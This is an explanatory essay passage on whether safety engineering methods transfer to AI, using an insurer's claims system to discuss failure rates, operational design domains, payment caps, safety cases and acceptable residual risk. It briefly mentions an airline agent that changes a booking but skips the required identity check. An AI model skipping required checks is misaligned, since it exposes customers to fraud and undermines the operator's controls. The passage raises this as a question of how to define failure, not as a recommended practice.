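The results also partly support the view that progress will bring reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the families, compared with 49.7% for Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra gained nine points on GPT-6 Astra. These gains were faster than those Rabanser and colleagues measured, although answering a short question is much simpler than completing an agent's task. The best model still failed about one family in 13. Misread images caused 73% of all wrong answers, so an insurer that uses a model to assess photographs has a particular reason to keep checking the model's answers.

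The reliability an operator needs also depends on how much the system does without human review. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Do the methods of safety engineering transfer?

Managing error requires some idea of how often a system fails. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objects to borrowing techniques developed for hardware, whose parts break at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a design flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, and only a change to the design removes the flaw.

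A systematic flaw can still have a failure rate, because the conditions that trigger it don't always occur. If the insurer's model always misreads one clause, and 1% of claims involve that clause, the flaw will make it wrong on 1% of claims. But that rate will change if the mix of claims does, as with the flood claims after a stormy winter.

A general-purpose model has no fixed mix of uses. Khlaaf argues that its risks are intractable because it has too many possible uses. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about agents. The classical definition of reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under stated conditions. This definition requires a clear idea of failure, a known pattern of use and limits on the conditions, and agents lack all three. For example, if an airline's agent makes the right change to a booking but skips the identity check,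 it is unclear whether the agent has failed.

A second model is also a weak backup if it shares the first one's mistakes. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of 18 models failed the same version of one spatial reasoning question, while the other three versions caused few errors.

There is also no agreement on how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI developers set their own thresholds and apply them differently, whereas the regulator in US aviation decides how often catastrophic accidents may occur. Data on the rarest and most severe harms is sparse or missing, so developers may have to rely on expert judgement. It is unclear, too, how to add up risks as different as fraud, discrimination and physical injury.

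Researchers disagree about whether safety cases can fill the gap. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the safety cases proposed for the most capable AI models, in which developers tend to argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft maker argues from design decisions it made throughout development, and test results are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues think the method can work for AI if developers start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the system. Otherwise, the safety case risks becoming a rubber stamp, or "paper safety". Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so fast.

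#### Making the problem smaller

Khlaaf proposes narrowing unbounded uses of AI by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, as developers of self-driving cars do. The insurer might limit its system to car claims under £2,000 that come with a garage invoice, and have a simple program send everything else to a clerk. It could then measure a meaningful error rate. This is easier for the insurer than for its model supplier, which sells the same model to thousands of customers and can't know all their uses.

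An operator can also limit the damage without knowing the failure rate. Suppose the insurer's payment software caps automatic payments at £2,000 per claim and £200,000 a day. If the software works, the insurer can't lose more than £200,000 before a person has to intervene, even if an update makes every decision wrong. The limit holds however closely the errors are related. It doesn't protect customers from wrongful rejections, so the insurer also needs the rule that only clerks can reject a claim.

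The payment limit is useful partly because it is independent of the model. It doesn't depend on the photographs or the claim, so misleading inputs can't change it. These measures address much of the objection for narrow systems whose worst outcome someone can cap, but less of it for a general agent with many tools, where nobody has listed the possible harms.

### When an improbable risk is still unacceptable

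A low probability of harm doesn't settle whether people should have to accept the risk. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (October 2026) address this problem for robots that keep learning after their release. They argue that nobody can align such robots perfectly with human values, so harmful incidents will happen. In their view, even when developers have done their best, the remaining risk must be limited and justified, and the judgement that it is acceptable must stay open to revision.

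A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. This depends on how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether anyone can repair the damage. A frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are small and easy to fix, while a catastrophic or irreversible harm can be unacceptable even if unlikely. The insurer could therefore defend many late refunds, but it could not justify leaving even one family in a flooded house by saying that such cases are rare.

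Whether it is justifiable to leave some error in a system depends on who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress. The insurer saves money by automating claims, while its customers suffer the wrongful rejections. Customers with flood claims also face five times the error rate of those with car claims at the same confidence score. Customers may not know how the insurer decides, or may have no better alternative, so the fact that they keep buying the policies doesn't make this fair. A quick appeal to a clerk who hasn't seen the system's decision would make the risk easier to justify.

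The judgement must also be open to revision because conditions change. Van Lier and colleagues give the example of playground equipment that designers made safe from falls but that now burns children in hotter summers. They recommend introducing robots in small steps, with the option to stop. The insurer could begin with small car claims and add other types only after auditing the results.

These conditions rule out a defence based on probability alone, but they don't set a numerical limit, and neither does the EU's AI Act. Van Lier and colleagues note that the main US guidance leaves the limit to organisations and regulators. The insurer therefore still has to choose one and defend it to the customers who would bear the errors.
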